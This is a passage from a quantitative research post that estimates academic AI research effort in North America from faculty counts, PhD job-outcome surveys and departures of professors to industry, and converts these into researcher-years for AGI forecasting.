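| Same, allowing for the delay | 2024–25 | 770 to 880 professors | Assumes hiring follows PhD specialties |
| Same, using AI's share of job advertisements from 2023 | 2024–25 | 730 professors | Relies on the PhD-based estimate for its starting point |
| Papers at AI conferences | Any year with a list of faculty | 13% to 45% of the invented department | Depends on the rule |
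| Roster sorted by subfield | 2023 study | Category containing AI is the largest | Category is much wider than AI |
| Job advertisements | 2024 | 180 posts, leading to about 135 hires | Measures a flow, and not all searches succeed |

The most plausible figure for 2024–25 is between 730 and 880 professors working on AI, but it includes only the departments that answered the survey. The 2025 data can be used to correct roughly for the missing departments. If these have, on average, between half and three quarters as many professors as those that answered, the total number of tenure-track professors rises from 4,791 to between 6,200 and 7,000. If 18% of them work on AI, that makes between 1,100 and 1,250 professors. A smaller share may work on AI in the missing departments, which would lower the estimate.

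Shares give a safer estimate of growth than these totals, because the response rate has changed so much. If AI's share of professors rose from 12.8% in 2007–08 to 18.2% in 2024–25, it grew by 2.1% a year. If the number of tenure-track professors also grew by 2.3% a year, as it did in CRA's fixed group after 2020, the number of AI professors grew by about 4.5% a year. That is well below the 11.4% that Davidson took from the growth in AI papers. Part of the difference may be real, since each professor can publish more and supervise more students. But the 4.5% leaves out existing professors who took up AI. The best way to count them would be a roster that lists each year's faculty by topic.

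## The move of PhDs and professors into industry

A count of professors leaves out researchers who work for companies, and a count of new doctorates includes them only in the year they graduate. How much this matters depends on how many people go to companies. The Taulbee Survey has a long annual record of this, because departments report each new PhD's specialty and first job.

### First jobs, 2010 to 2024

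Stanford HAI used the survey responses to chart how many new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry, academia and government. In the table, the government figure is the total minus the industry and academia figures.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | All three | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 134 | 48% |
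| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 154 | 66% |
| 2013 | 74 | 51 | 7 | 132 | 56% |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 8 | 136 | 63% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 201 | 67% |
| 2017 | 116 | 60 | 2 | 178 | 65% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 3 | 238 | 68% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 | 70% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
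| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

Almost equal numbers of new AI PhDs went into industry and academia in 2010 and 2011. By 2024 the number going into industry had nearly quadrupled, and the number going into academia had doubled. The growth in academia came late, since fewer new AI PhDs went there in 2020 than in 2010.

The early figures cover about 150 graduates a year, so chance alone would typically move industry's share by four percentage points, and the jump in 2012 and the drop in 2013 may not mean much. The fall from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024 is too large to attribute to chance.

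The number of new AI PhDs going into industry was nearly flat between 2022 and 2024, rising from 280 to 288, while industry's share fell by 12 points. In the highlights of its chapter, Stanford HAI writes that the share "has stayed flat" since 2022, though it reports the fall later in the chapter. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional PhDs over those two years, with 8 going to industry and 6 to government, but the highlights credit academia with all of the growth. The number going into academia nearly doubled, from 79 to 145, and academia's share rose by half, from 22% to 33%, but Stanford HAI describes the share as nearly doubling.

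The year labels are also ambiguous. Stanford HAI credits the chart to Taulbee surveys from 2011 to 2025, one year later than the labels. The dates in the credit are probably years of publication, because Stanford HAI says the chapter's figures for higher education cover 2023–24. If they are survey years instead, the 2024 figures come from the 2025 survey, which covers degrees awarded in 2024–25.

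The figures for computing as a whole support this. According to CRA, industry's share of new computing PhDs fell in 2023 and 2024 and rose in 2025. If the label 2024 meant 2024–25, AI would have moved in the opposite direction from computing that year. So 2024 most likely means the academic year 2023–24, and 2010 means 2009–10.

### Who is in the denominator

Stanford HAI gives two figures for industry's share in 2024, 65% in its text and 62.75% in its chart. The first is 288 out of the 442 graduates in the three sectors. The second implies a total of 459, which adds 17 graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in the survey's "other" category. Neither figure includes graduates whose departments didn't report a job.

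CRA's detailed table for 2006–07 shows how much such choices matter. All the rows below describe the same group of AI and robotics PhDs.

| Graduates included | Number | In industry | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes, without postdocs | 152 | 81 | 53% |
| Industry, academia and government jobs in North America | 151 | 75 | 50% |
| Same, plus jobs abroad | 171 | 81 | 47% |
| All known outcomes | 178 | 81 | 46% |
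| Everyone, including unknown outcomes | 201 | 81 | 40% |

Comparing the last row for one year with the first row for another could show a 13-point change even if nothing had changed. The third row is the closest match to Stanford HAI's sectors, though the chart may leave out jobs abroad. On either basis, industry's share in 2006–07 was about the same as in 2010 and 2011.

Unknown outcomes have become a bigger problem since then. In 2006–07, departments did not report an outcome for 11% of AI and robotics PhDs. In the 2025 survey, they did not report one for 578 of the 2,093 computing PhDs awarded in the United States, or 28%. Industry hired 935 of the graduates, which is 62% of those with a known outcome but only 45% of the total. Industry's true share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%, depending on how many of the graduates with unknown outcomes went to companies.

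Jobs abroad matter less, since CRA found that 88.8% of the 2006 to 2011 computing PhD graduates whose location was known had stayed in North America. Those who leave are more likely than those who stay to take academic jobs. In 2006–07, 94 of the 146 who went abroad joined universities and 42 joined companies. Leaving them out therefore slightly raises industry's share. Their exclusion is right for a measure of North American research but not for a measure of world research.

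Postdocs are harder to classify because they hold temporary research posts at universities. The Taulbee Survey counts them under academia, but many will leave these posts within a few years, and those who join a company still appear under academia in a table of first jobs. CRA reported that 141 of the AI PhDs in the surveys of 2008 to 2011 became postdocs and 327 went to industry. That is 43 postdocs for every 100 industry hires, compared with 31 for computing as a whole.

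The chart counts professors and postdocs together, so the 145 graduates who went into academia in 2024 should not be read as 145 new professors. Of the 87 AI and robotics PhDs who took academic jobs in 2006–07, at home or abroad, only 28 had tenure-track posts in PhD-granting departments. Stanford HAI argues that the recent rise in academic jobs challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, but its argument would be stronger if the chart separated professors from postdocs.

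### AI compared with the rest of computing

In 2006–07, new AI PhDs were less likely to go into industry than new computing PhDs overall. In CRA's table, 81 of the 178 AI and robotics PhDs with known outcomes (46%) went into industry, compared with 804 of 1,456 (55%) for all computing PhDs. Four years earlier, the shares were nearly equal, at 30% for AI and robotics and 29% for all computing.

By 2022, 77% of new AI PhDs went into industry, well above the 63% of new computing PhDs in CRA's fixed group of units. In 2024 the figures were 65% and 55%. The two series have slightly different denominators, and using 62.75% for AI narrows the 2024 gap to eight points. Even so, the share of new PhDs going into industry went from about ten points lower in AI than in computing to about ten points higher.

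This comparison is better evidence of a change specific to AI than industry's share of AI PhDs on its own, because a good or bad year for technology companies affects both groups. Part of the swing may come from the survey moving robotics out of the AI category in 2007–08. Graduates in robotics and vision were more likely than AI graduates to become postdocs, so removing them would raise industry's share of the rest. But they made up only about a quarter of the combined group in the 2008 to 2011 surveys, so the effect is probably a few percentage points at most.

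### Why 2004 is a poor starting point

The share of new AI PhDs going into industry is often said to have risen from 21% in 2004 to about 70%. The 70% figure is sound, but 2004 is a poor starting point for the comparison. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of research norms in AI, takes the 70% from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), and it matches the 2020 figure in Stanford HAI's data.

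The table gives industry's and academia's shares of all new computing PhDs with known outcomes. Most of the figures up to 2002–03 come from a page of Taulbee data that Henry Walker compiled at Grinnell College. His page groups the self-employed with industry. Most of the later figures come from Zweben.

| Academic year | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 56% | 35% |
| 1997–98 | 52% | 39% |
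| 1998–99 | 53% | 42% |
| 1999–2000 | 51% | 42% |
| 2000–01 | 50% | 43% |
| 2001–02 | 39% | 53% |
| 2002–03 | 30% | 63% |
| 2003–04 | – | 60% |
| 2004–05 | 40% | 43% |
| 2005–06 | 49% | 33% |
| 2006–07 | 52% | 32% |
| 2007–08 | 57% | 30% |

In the late 1990s, about half of new computing PhDs usually went into industry. After the dot-com crash, the number who joined companies or worked for themselves fell from 377 in 2000–01 to 225 in 2002–03, while universities hired more. CRA attributed the shift to economic conditions in industry. *2003-2004 Taulbee Survey* (Zweben, 2005) found that 60% of new PhDs with known jobs still went into academia in 2003–04. That share fell to 43% the following year. A series that starts in 2004 therefore reflects the recovery from the crash as well as any lasting move out of universities.

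The federal census of doctorates has the same low point. NCSES's *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments* covers graduates in computer and information sciences who had a definite job in the United States. It leaves out postdocs, so industry's share is higher than in the Taulbee Survey.

| Year | Graduates with a definite job | Industry | Academia |
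|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 398 | 49.5% | 41.5% |
| 1999 | 462 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| 2004 | 391 | 38.9% | 52.7% |
| 2009 | 731 | 64.2% | 28.6% |
| 2014 | 819 | 71.7% | 21.7% |
| 2019 | 1,138 | 69.3% | 22.3% |
| 2024 | 1,372 | 65.4% | 27.6% |

Industry's share rose by 27 points between 2004 and 2024, but by 16 points if measured from 1994 and only 11 from 1999. The new field codes introduced in 2021 make the last row less comparable with the others, but the share peaked in 2014, well before that change. It was always lower than in engineering, where industry's share was 74% in both 1999 and 2024.

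For AI itself, 21% is believable for one bad year. In CRA's table for 2002–03, 37 of the 123 AI and robotics PhDs with known outcomes (30%) went to industry, and in a group that small, the share could easily shift by several points by chance. By 2006–07 it was 46%. About half of the rise from 21% to 70% had therefore happened within three years, long before the 2012 image-recognition results that drew companies to deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks).

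Neither Walker's page nor the federal table gives separate figures for AI in the late 1990s, but the figures for computing allow a rough estimate. If industry's share of new AI PhDs was equal to its share of new computing PhDs, as in 2002–03, or ten points lower, as in 2006–07, it was between 40% and 56% before the crash. The rise to 70% would then be between 14 and 30 points rather than 49 points, which is still large. Stanford HAI's data, which start at 49% in 2010, show a rise in the same range.

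### Earlier losses of staff

Companies had hired heavily from computing departments before, most notably around 1980. But the evidence from that period mostly covers students and new PhDs and doesn't show how many professors left for companies.

Departments also worried about keeping professors during the dot-com boom. By 2002–03, CRA thought this "retention problem" had gone away on its own. That year, 89 people, less than 2% of all faculty, left academia through death, retirement or a job elsewhere. The next year, 75 out of 5,919 left. In computing as a whole, few professors were leaving for companies just before the AI departures began.

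### Counting the professors who left

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to count every AI professor who left a North American university for a company between 2004 and 2018. They searched LinkedIn for AI professors, partly by looking up 7,650 reviewers and committee members from three large AI conferences. They found 14,532 profiles, of which 4,086 belonged to people who had held tenured or tenure-track posts. They then looked for professors who had moved to a company or added a company job to their university one.

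Of the 211 professors identified as moving into industry, 149 took jobs at existing companies and 62 founded startups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. One professor left in 2004, compared with 40 in each of 2017 and 2018.

The departing professors were also increasingly prominent, which a headcount wouldn't show. Gofman and Jin added up the citations of all the AI professors in their sample at universities that lost at least one of them. Those who left accounted for around 5% of the total between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19% in 2018.

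Gofman and Jin's sample of 84 universities had an average of seven AI professors each, or about 590 in total. The 40 departures would be about 7% of them, several times the rate at which faculty left academia for any reason in the early 2000s. The true rate was likely lower, because the average covers several years and there were probably more AI professors by 2018.

The count has errors in both directions. In case studies of four universities, the LinkedIn sample included an average of 71% of the AI professors. If departures were missing at the same rate, the real total would be nearly 300. Coverage may also be worse for the early years. LinkedIn opened in 2003, and someone who left a university in 2004 and retired soon afterwards had little reason to join. In that case, part of the measured growth in departures comes from LinkedIn's better coverage of later years.

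The figures have also changed between versions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gave an earlier count of 221 departures. An update in the AI Index (2021) listed 42 for 2018 and 33 for 2019, and ranked Georgia Tech second, with 14 departures. In the 2022 version, Georgia Tech is no longer among the top three. These revisions leave the upward trend intact, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between years or universities. Departures also fell in 2019, so the trend up to 2018 can't simply be extended to later years.

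### Effects on students

When a professor leaves, the university loses some teaching and supervision as well as the professor's research. To look for an effect on startups, Gofman and Jin tracked 504 people who graduated from the 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI companies. They compared universities that had lost more professors with those that had lost fewer, controlling for fixed differences between universities and for changes over time that affected all of them.

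When the departure rate of tenured professors rose by one standard deviation four to six years before students graduated, nearly 5% fewer students went on to found AI startups, and the startups' early funding fell by 20%. Departures in the last three years before graduation had no significant effect. Gofman and Jin's explanation is that students who arrive after a professor has left learn less about AI, whereas those already there have had some time with that professor.

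Startups in other areas of information technology were not affected, which makes it less likely that the universities were declining in general. But the study is observational, and its estimate has been unstable. *Measurement in AI Policy* put the fall in the number of founders at 13%.

They also found no sign that departures made it harder for a university to attract talented PhD students, judging by how many winners of prestigious AI fellowships enrolled. So the loss of professors need not reduce the number of doctorates, which is used to measure research effort, even if it makes the training worse.

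### Following people through their jobs

*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki and colleagues, also found a growing flow of researchers from universities to companies, especially Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Researchers in industry published less than academics but received twice as many citations on average. Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show what the people who moved would have done if they had stayed.

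Publications are a poor way to track researchers who move into industry, because those who do often stop publishing. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) instead matched paper authors to employment records at the US Census Bureau. This let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from job to job, including those who stopped publishing. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, and moves out of universities became more frequent after 2017.

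Researchers who moved permanently to industry then published 65% fewer papers a year than similar people who changed jobs within academia. As a result, industry's share of AI papers rose only 5 points, from 27% to 32%, while its share of people rose 20 points, so counting papers would miss most of the shift.

The 68% figure also has weaknesses. Akcigit and colleagues counted every employer outside higher education as industry, so the figure includes people at government laboratories and nonprofits if the records cover their jobs. They defined an AI researcher as someone who has published more papers in AI and neighbouring topics than in any other field, so a person who wrote two such papers as a student and now manages a sales team still counts. The records also omit some doctoral students who live on stipends, which makes academia look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the figure leaves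 out people who do AI research at companies but have never published, and their number has probably grown.

### Part-time and joint posts

Of the 211 professors whom Gofman and Jin counted, 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept a university post. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* describes how universities near technology centres let well-known professors stay on while they spend much of their time at a company. These professors may look the same as full-time ones on a faculty list.

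If the 70 spent half their time at a company, universities lost the equivalent of 176 professors, not 211. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs, and their records leave out consulting fees paid to people who aren't employees. Professors therefore probably spend more time working for companies than either study measured, and a count that treats everyone on a faculty list as equally available for university research will be increasingly wrong.

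But someone who moves to a company can still contribute to the field as a whole. A professor who spends 40% of the working week on research will do more after taking a full-time research job, but may do less if the new job is mostly management. Gofman and Jin's data can't distinguish these cases and don't count people who return to universities. Akcigit and colleagues' shares do allow for returns, because the shares are based on where people work each year.

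### The 2025 survey

The fall in industry's share after 2022 may already be over. In the fixed group of units that CRA followed, which covers all of computing, industry took the following shares of PhDs awarded in the United States with known outcomes:

| Year | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.4% | – |
| 2022 | 63.1% | – |
| 2023 | 60.0% | – |
| 2024 | 54.8% | 40.1% |
| 2025 | 61.4% | 33.1% |

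Industry's share was almost the same in 2025 as in 2020, so the low figure for 2024 looks more like a temporary dip than the start of a return to universities. CRA doesn't explain the dip. One possible cause is weak hiring by companies, since academia's share also peaked after the dot-com crash and then fell quickly.

AI-specific shares for 2025 are needed to tell whether AI followed the same path. Between 2022 and 2024, industry's share of new PhDs was 10 to 14 percentage points higher for AI than for computing. If the gap was still about ten points in 2024–25, roughly 71% of new AI PhDs went to industry that year, close to the 2019 level. This is only a projection, and the gap had been narrowing.

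### Consequences for academic counts

Far more new PhDs than professors have moved into industry. Stanford HAI's data include 889 new AI PhDs who joined industry between 2010 and 2018, while Gofman and Jin counted 211 professors who moved over a longer period. Both counts are incomplete. An average of 80 new AI PhDs a year joined industry from 2010 to 2015, and 282 a year from 2022 to 2024.

A count of professors therefore misses a growing part of the field's effort, especially from the mid-2010s. Akcigit and colleagues' figures imply that universities' share of AI researchers fell from 52% to 32% between 2001 and 2019. Over those years, even a perfect count of university researchers would have understated the field's annual growth by nearly three percentage points.

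Moves into industry distort doctorate counts less than faculty counts, because a department reports a new PhD whether the graduate joins Stanford or Google. The counts for 2010 to 2024 include 2,263 AI PhDs who started in industry, more than twice the 1,051 who started in academia. But the Taulbee Survey's AI column omits company researchers who are engineers without doctorates, physicists who changed fields or people with PhDs from other continents. It also classifies graduates by employer rather than by the work they do, so a graduate who builds advertising software counts the same as one who trains new models.

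## From annual counts to researcher-years

Converting counts of doctorates and professors into researcher-years means estimating how many AI professors, postdocs and doctoral students there were each year, multiplying each group by the share of its time spent on research, and adding up the years. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published series. It covers only universities in the United States and Canada, and several of its inputs are guesses.

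### Professors who leave and arrive

The number of professors changes according to a simple formula:

professors next year = professors this year × (1 − exit rate) + hires

The exit rate should include only people who leave universities altogether. A professor who moves from Ohio to Texas leaves one department but joins another, so the total stays the same.

*Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* compared the professors in 205 North American computer science departments in 2011 and 2017. Of about 5,190 professors in 2011, 582 had left by 2017, an exit rate of 2.0% a year. Another 1,393 had arrived, bringing the total to about 6,000. The raw data, which a program collected from department websites, had shown 1,776 departures, or nearly 7% a year. People then checked a tenth of the names and found that most of the "missing" professors were still in post. Anyone who tracks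 AI professors by matching names needs to do a similar check.

Two snapshots also miss people who were hired after 2011 and left before 2017, so 2.0% is probably a little low. The same study cites Taulbee figures showing that 818 people left academia between 2012 and 2016, or about 3% of professors a year.

More recent figures are similar. In 2025, CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* recorded 267 losses at 109 units. Of these, 130 were deaths, retirements or moves to non-academic jobs, and 101 were moves to other universities. If the units were of average size, they had about 5,000 professors and instructors in total, and the 130 losses were about 2.6% of them. Using all 267 would double the rate, mainly by counting people who only changed universities.

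Across all subjects the rate is probably higher. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recorded 90,978 departures among 295,089 American professors from 2011 to 2020, which is at least 3% a year. Professors leave more often as they approach retirement, so *Gendered hiring and attrition on the path to parity for academic faculty* models faculty numbers with different rates for different career stages. A single rate will be too high for a field that has just hired many young professors. The calculation below uses 3%, with 2% and 5% as alternatives.

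### How many students stand behind each doctorate

There are two ways to estimate the number of AI doctoral students. One is to multiply total enrollment by AI's share of new PhDs. The other is to multiply the number of AI doctorates by the number of students per doctorate, which has to allow for people who drop out:

students per doctorate = Y + d × (1 − c) / c

Here Y is the number of years a graduate takes, d is the number of years a dropout stays, and c is the share of students who finish. The fraction (1 − c) / c is the number of dropouts for each graduate.

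Y is somewhere between five and seven years. The Taulbee Survey put it at about five in the late 1990s. The National Academies report a median of 7 years for computer and information sciences in 2023, down from 7.8 in 2018. They measure from the start of graduate school, so their figure includes time spent on a master's degree.

Completion rates for computing are harder to find, but they can be roughly estimated from enrollment data. According to the Computing Research Association, departments enrolled 2,630 new doctoral students in autumn 2007. They awarded an average of about 1,850 PhDs a year over the seven years to 2017–18, the period in which most of those students would have finished. If the same departments had answered the survey every year, these figures would imply a completion rate of about 70%.

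With Y at 6.5 years, c at 70% and d at a guessed 2.5 years, the formula gives 7.6 students per doctorate. That matches the ratio in the surveys for 1997–98 and 2006–07, and CRA's fixed group of departments had 7.4 in 2025. The calculation uses 7.5 throughout.

A constant ratio makes the estimate too low when AI is growing quickly. Students choose their subject years before they graduate, so AI's share of current students will be higher than its share of new PhDs.

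### How much time goes to research

The best figures for professors come from a survey reported in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (Myers, Tham and colleagues, 2023). They invited about 131,000 professors at the American universities that spend the most on research to take it. Respondents expected to work about 50 hours a week over the following five years.

Three other papers use the same survey. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) puts the average share of time spent on research at 39%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) gives 18.5 hours of research a week. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) gives 20 hours, or 38%, plus another 7 hours, or 15%, spent raising money. If writing grant proposals counts as research, the weight for a professor rises from 0.39 to about 0.53.

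Only 3.3% of the invited professors answered, and they came from every field. The averages also leave out the 5% of respondents who did no research. Myers and colleagues found that professors' research time falls after tenure, largely because administrative work increases.

The evidence is weaker for students and postdocs. *The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) estimates that they spend 70% to 90% of their time on research, but that estimate is for physicists. The midpoint of the range gives a weight of 0.8.

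Postdocs can be estimated from the number of professors. CRA's table of hiring plans for 2025 lists 323 postdocs and 3,571 tenure-track professors, or about 9 postdocs for every 100 professors. AI may well have more, since its graduates have been more likely than others to become postdocs. The full formula is then:

academic researcher-years = 0.39 × professors + 0.8 × postdocs + 0.8 × doctoral students

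### One year in full

For example, departments in the 2006–07 survey reported 13,506 doctoral students, and 14.9% of PhDs with a known specialty were in AI and robotics. Multiplying the two gives about 2,000 AI students.

Two corrections are needed, and they nearly cancel out. PhDs without a specialty were probably less likely than the others to be in AI, and allowing for this lowers AI's share of all PhDs to 12.7% and the number of students to about 1,710. Some departments also didn't answer. If these were 73% as productive as the others, as in 1995, including them raises the number of students by 19%, to about 2,030.

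Taking 12.7% of the 4,390 tenure-track faculty reported in 2007–08 gives about 560 AI professors, or 690 after allowing for missing departments. That implies about 60 postdocs.

| Group | People | Weight | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doctoral students | 2,030 | 0.8 | 1,620 |
| AI professors | 690 | 0.39 | 270 |
| AI postdocs | 60 | 0.8 | 50 |
| Total | 2,780 | – | 1,940 |

Students supply more than four fifths of the total because there are three of them for every professor and they spend twice the share of their time on research.

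### From 1975 to 2024

Applying the same method to other years takes more guesswork. For 1975, 1983 and 1993, the number of computing PhDs comes from federal counts, which leave out Canada. AI's share in those years is unknown, so the calculation uses the 12.7% from 2006–07.

The 2015 figure is based on the 2010–11 survey, which gives about 300 AI doctorates after the same corrections. The number of AI PhDs with known jobs didn't grow between then and 2015. For 2024, the calculation uses 900, the middle of the plausible range of 700 to 1,100. It assumes that AI doctorates grew at a constant rate between these years.

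The number of professors starts at 120 in 1975, assuming that each of the 60 departments had 16 professors. It then follows the stock-flow formula. Hires are set at 40% of AI doctorates until 1993, 22% until 2007 and 13% after that, which keeps the number of professors close to the estimates for 1989–90, 2007–08 and 2024–25. The falling percentages are consistent with PhDs moving into industry.

| Year | AI doctorates | AI students | AI professors | Researcher-years | Annual growth since previous row |
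|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 27 | 200 | 120 | 220 | – |
| 1983 | 36 | 270 | 180 | 300 | 4% |
| 1993 | 112 | 840 | 360 | 840 | 11% |
| 2007 | 270 | 2,030 | 690 | 1,940 | 6% |
| 2015 | 300 | 2,250 | 810 | 2,170 | 1% |
| 2024 | 900 | 6,750 | 1,160 | 5,940 | 12% |

Adding up all fifty years gives about 79,000 researcher-years.

Enrollment data provide an only partly independent check on the table's last row. The Computing Research Association counted 19,052 doctoral students in 2024–25. Applying AI's 28% share from 2022–23 and the same two corrections gives about 6,500 AI students, close to the table's 6,750.

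The next table adds a low and a high case. The low case counts only theses under the AI heading, without robotics, and weights students at 0.4. The high case includes robotics, computer vision and AI theses from other departments, such as electrical engineering, and weights students at 0.9.

| Year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 120 | 220 | 380 |
| 1983 | 170 | 300 | 520 |
| 1993 | 430 | 840 | 1,480 |
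| 2007 | 970 | 1,940 | 3,430 |
| 2015 | 1,100 | 2,170 | 3,840 |
| 2024 | 2,780 | 5,940 | 10,580 |
| Total, 1975–2024 | 39,000 | 79,000 | 139,000 |
| Annual growth, 1975–2024 | 6.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The high total is more than three times the low one, but the growth rates are almost the same because most of the choices change every year's count by a similar percentage. The growth rates look a little more alike than they should, because the high case adds the same percentage for other departments in every year, although electrical engineering probably mattered more in the 1980s.

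Uncertainty about AI's share in the early years hardly affects the total, since there was so little research then, but it does affect growth. If the share until 1993 were a third lower than assumed, the total would fall by less than a tenth, while growth from 1975 to 2024 would rise from 7.0% to 7.9% a year. If it were a third higher, growth would be 6.4% a year.

### Which assumptions matter most

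The table shows what happens to the middle total of 79,000 when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Range | Total researcher-years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | AI heading alone, to AI with robotics, vision and other departments | 68,000 to 126,000 | −14% to +60% |
| Weight given to students | 0.4 to 0.9 | 45,000 to 87,000 | −42% to +11% |
| PhDs without a specialty | None in AI, to the same share as the rest | 70,000 to 92,000 | −11% to +17% |
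| Departments that didn't answer | Half as productive as the others, to equally productive | 74,000 to 84,000 | −6% to +7% |
| Exit rate of professors | 5% to 2% | 76,000 to 80,000 | −3% to +2% |

The order of the assumptions depends on the ranges. The first two are close, and the weight given to students would come first if the low end of its range should be below 0.4. Nonresponse comes fourth only if some correction is made for it. Ignoring it would lower the total by about 20% and reduce annual growth from 7.0% to 5.9%.

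The exit rate matters least because professors supply so little of the total. A month spent reading a sample of dissertations from the 1980s, or finding out how computing students spend their time, would improve the estimate more than the same month spent tracing what happened to every professor. The exit rate would matter much more in a series that counted only professors.

### Growth depends on the starting year

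In Stanford HAI's chart, the number of new AI PhDs with known jobs rose from 154 in 2010 to 442 in 2024. It grew 7.8% a year, a rate that doubles the number in about nine years. But the number had dropped to 123 in 2015, and from then it grew 15.3% a year, which doubles it in about five years.

Both figures are correct, but neither is a safe basis for a projection. The first depends heavily on just two years, and the second starts from the lowest point in the series. A trend line fitted to all fifteen years gives 9.0%.

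Even that probably understates growth in the number of graduates, because the survey's response rate fell from 74% to 50% over the period. Correcting for this as before adds about two percentage points to the annual growth rate.

In earlier decades, AI publications grew much faster than the reconstructed research effort. Muehlhauser and Sinick found that the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, which is growth of about 15% a year or more. In the reconstruction's middle case, research effort grew by 7.8% a year from 1975 to 1993. Some of the gap may come from researchers publishing more and from databases covering recent papers better than old ones. AI's share of PhDs may also have been rising, in which case the reconstruction overestimates research effort in the 1970s.

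### What the total does to a forecast

If effort grows steadily, a large part of all the research ever done is recent. Suppose effort grows continuously at a rate g. The total to date is then always the current year's effort divided by g, so the total also grows at rate g. T years ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), which means that the share of all past effort falling in the last T years is:

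1 − e^(−gT)

At a growth rate of 7.5%, the last ten years account for 53% of all the effort so far. The share is 26% at 3% growth and 78% at 15%. In the middle case above, 2015 to 2024 accounts for 48% of the effort since 1975.

The historian Derek de Solla Price used the same arithmetic in a well-known claim, which Muehlhauser and Sinick quote. He found that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years and concluded that 80% to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were still alive. At that rate, seven eighths of the total were added in the last three doublings, or 45 years.

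About half of the researcher-years spent on AI over the past fifty years came in the last ten. A forecaster who assumes that each researcher-year had the same chance of producing AGI should therefore give the last decade without AGI about as much weight as the previous four combined.

Davidson instead treats each 1% increase in the total as a trial, so only percentage growth matters. If the total grows at a constant percentage rate, each calendar year contains the same number of trials, and the method is equivalent to counting calendar years with a higher chance of success in each.

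The future growth rate still matters a great deal. Starting from the middle total for 2024, the number of 1% increases by the end of 2036 would be:

- about 65 if effort stays at its 2024 level
- about 90 if it grows by 7% a year, the average since 1975
- about 110 if it grows by 12% a year, as it did after 2015

The first case is plausible for universities, since the number of new computer science doctoral students in CRA's fixed group fell 15% in 2025. In Davidson's model, growth of 7% a year would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 4% and 8%. But 7% is the growth rate of academic research in North America, and research at companies has grown faster.

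### Are all researcher-years equal?

The calculation treats an hour of research by a first-year student in 1975 as equal to an hour by a senior professor in 2024. The best defence is that a researcher-year measures the effort put into research rather than its results. Economic models of research already have a separate term for how past progress makes new discoveries easier or harder. A forecaster who also gives modern researchers extra weight for having better tools counts the same progress twice.

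Output is also a poor guide to how productive each person's research time is. Myers and colleagues found that the professors who publish most per year aren't always the most productive per hour of research, because some have more time for it.

But students and professors are unlikely to be interchangeable. Students spend much of their research time learning how to do research, and they depend on supervisors to choose problems and spot mistakes. In Larivière's study of Quebec, doctoral students contributed to only about a third of papers. If students did a third of AI research in 2006–07, their combined work would equal half that of professors and postdocs, and the year's total would be about 480 researcher-years instead of 1,940. That is probably too low for AI, since the Quebec figure covers every discipline, but it suggests that a weight of 0.8 is generous.

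It is less clear whether a researcher in 1975 should count for more or less than one in 2024. A researcher today can run experiments in an afternoon that were impossible in 1975, and can download software that an earlier researcher would have had to write. But Muehlhauser and Sinick list studies that found falling output per researcher across science and technology, measured for example by patents, along with longer training and larger teams. Those studies aren't specific to AI, and output may have fallen because problems became harder rather than because researchers became less able.

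Equal weights are a reasonable simplification for estimating growth rates. Students' share of the effort rose from about 75% in 1975 to 91% in 2024, so their weight affects the growth rate, but halving it lowers annual growth only from 7.0% to 6.7%. Equal weights could be badly misleading for totals and for comparisons with companies that employ few students.

### Research done by AI systems

A headcount also leaves out the research that AI systems now do themselves, which Cunningham and colleagues (2026) count as a separate input.

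Suppose the number of researchers stays constant for three years while AI systems go from doing none of the work to doing a quarter of it. If people do as much as before, total effort rises by a third, or about 10% a year, while the headcount shows no growth. This error has been negligible for most of the period since 1975, but a series that continues past the mid-2020s will need an estimate of it.
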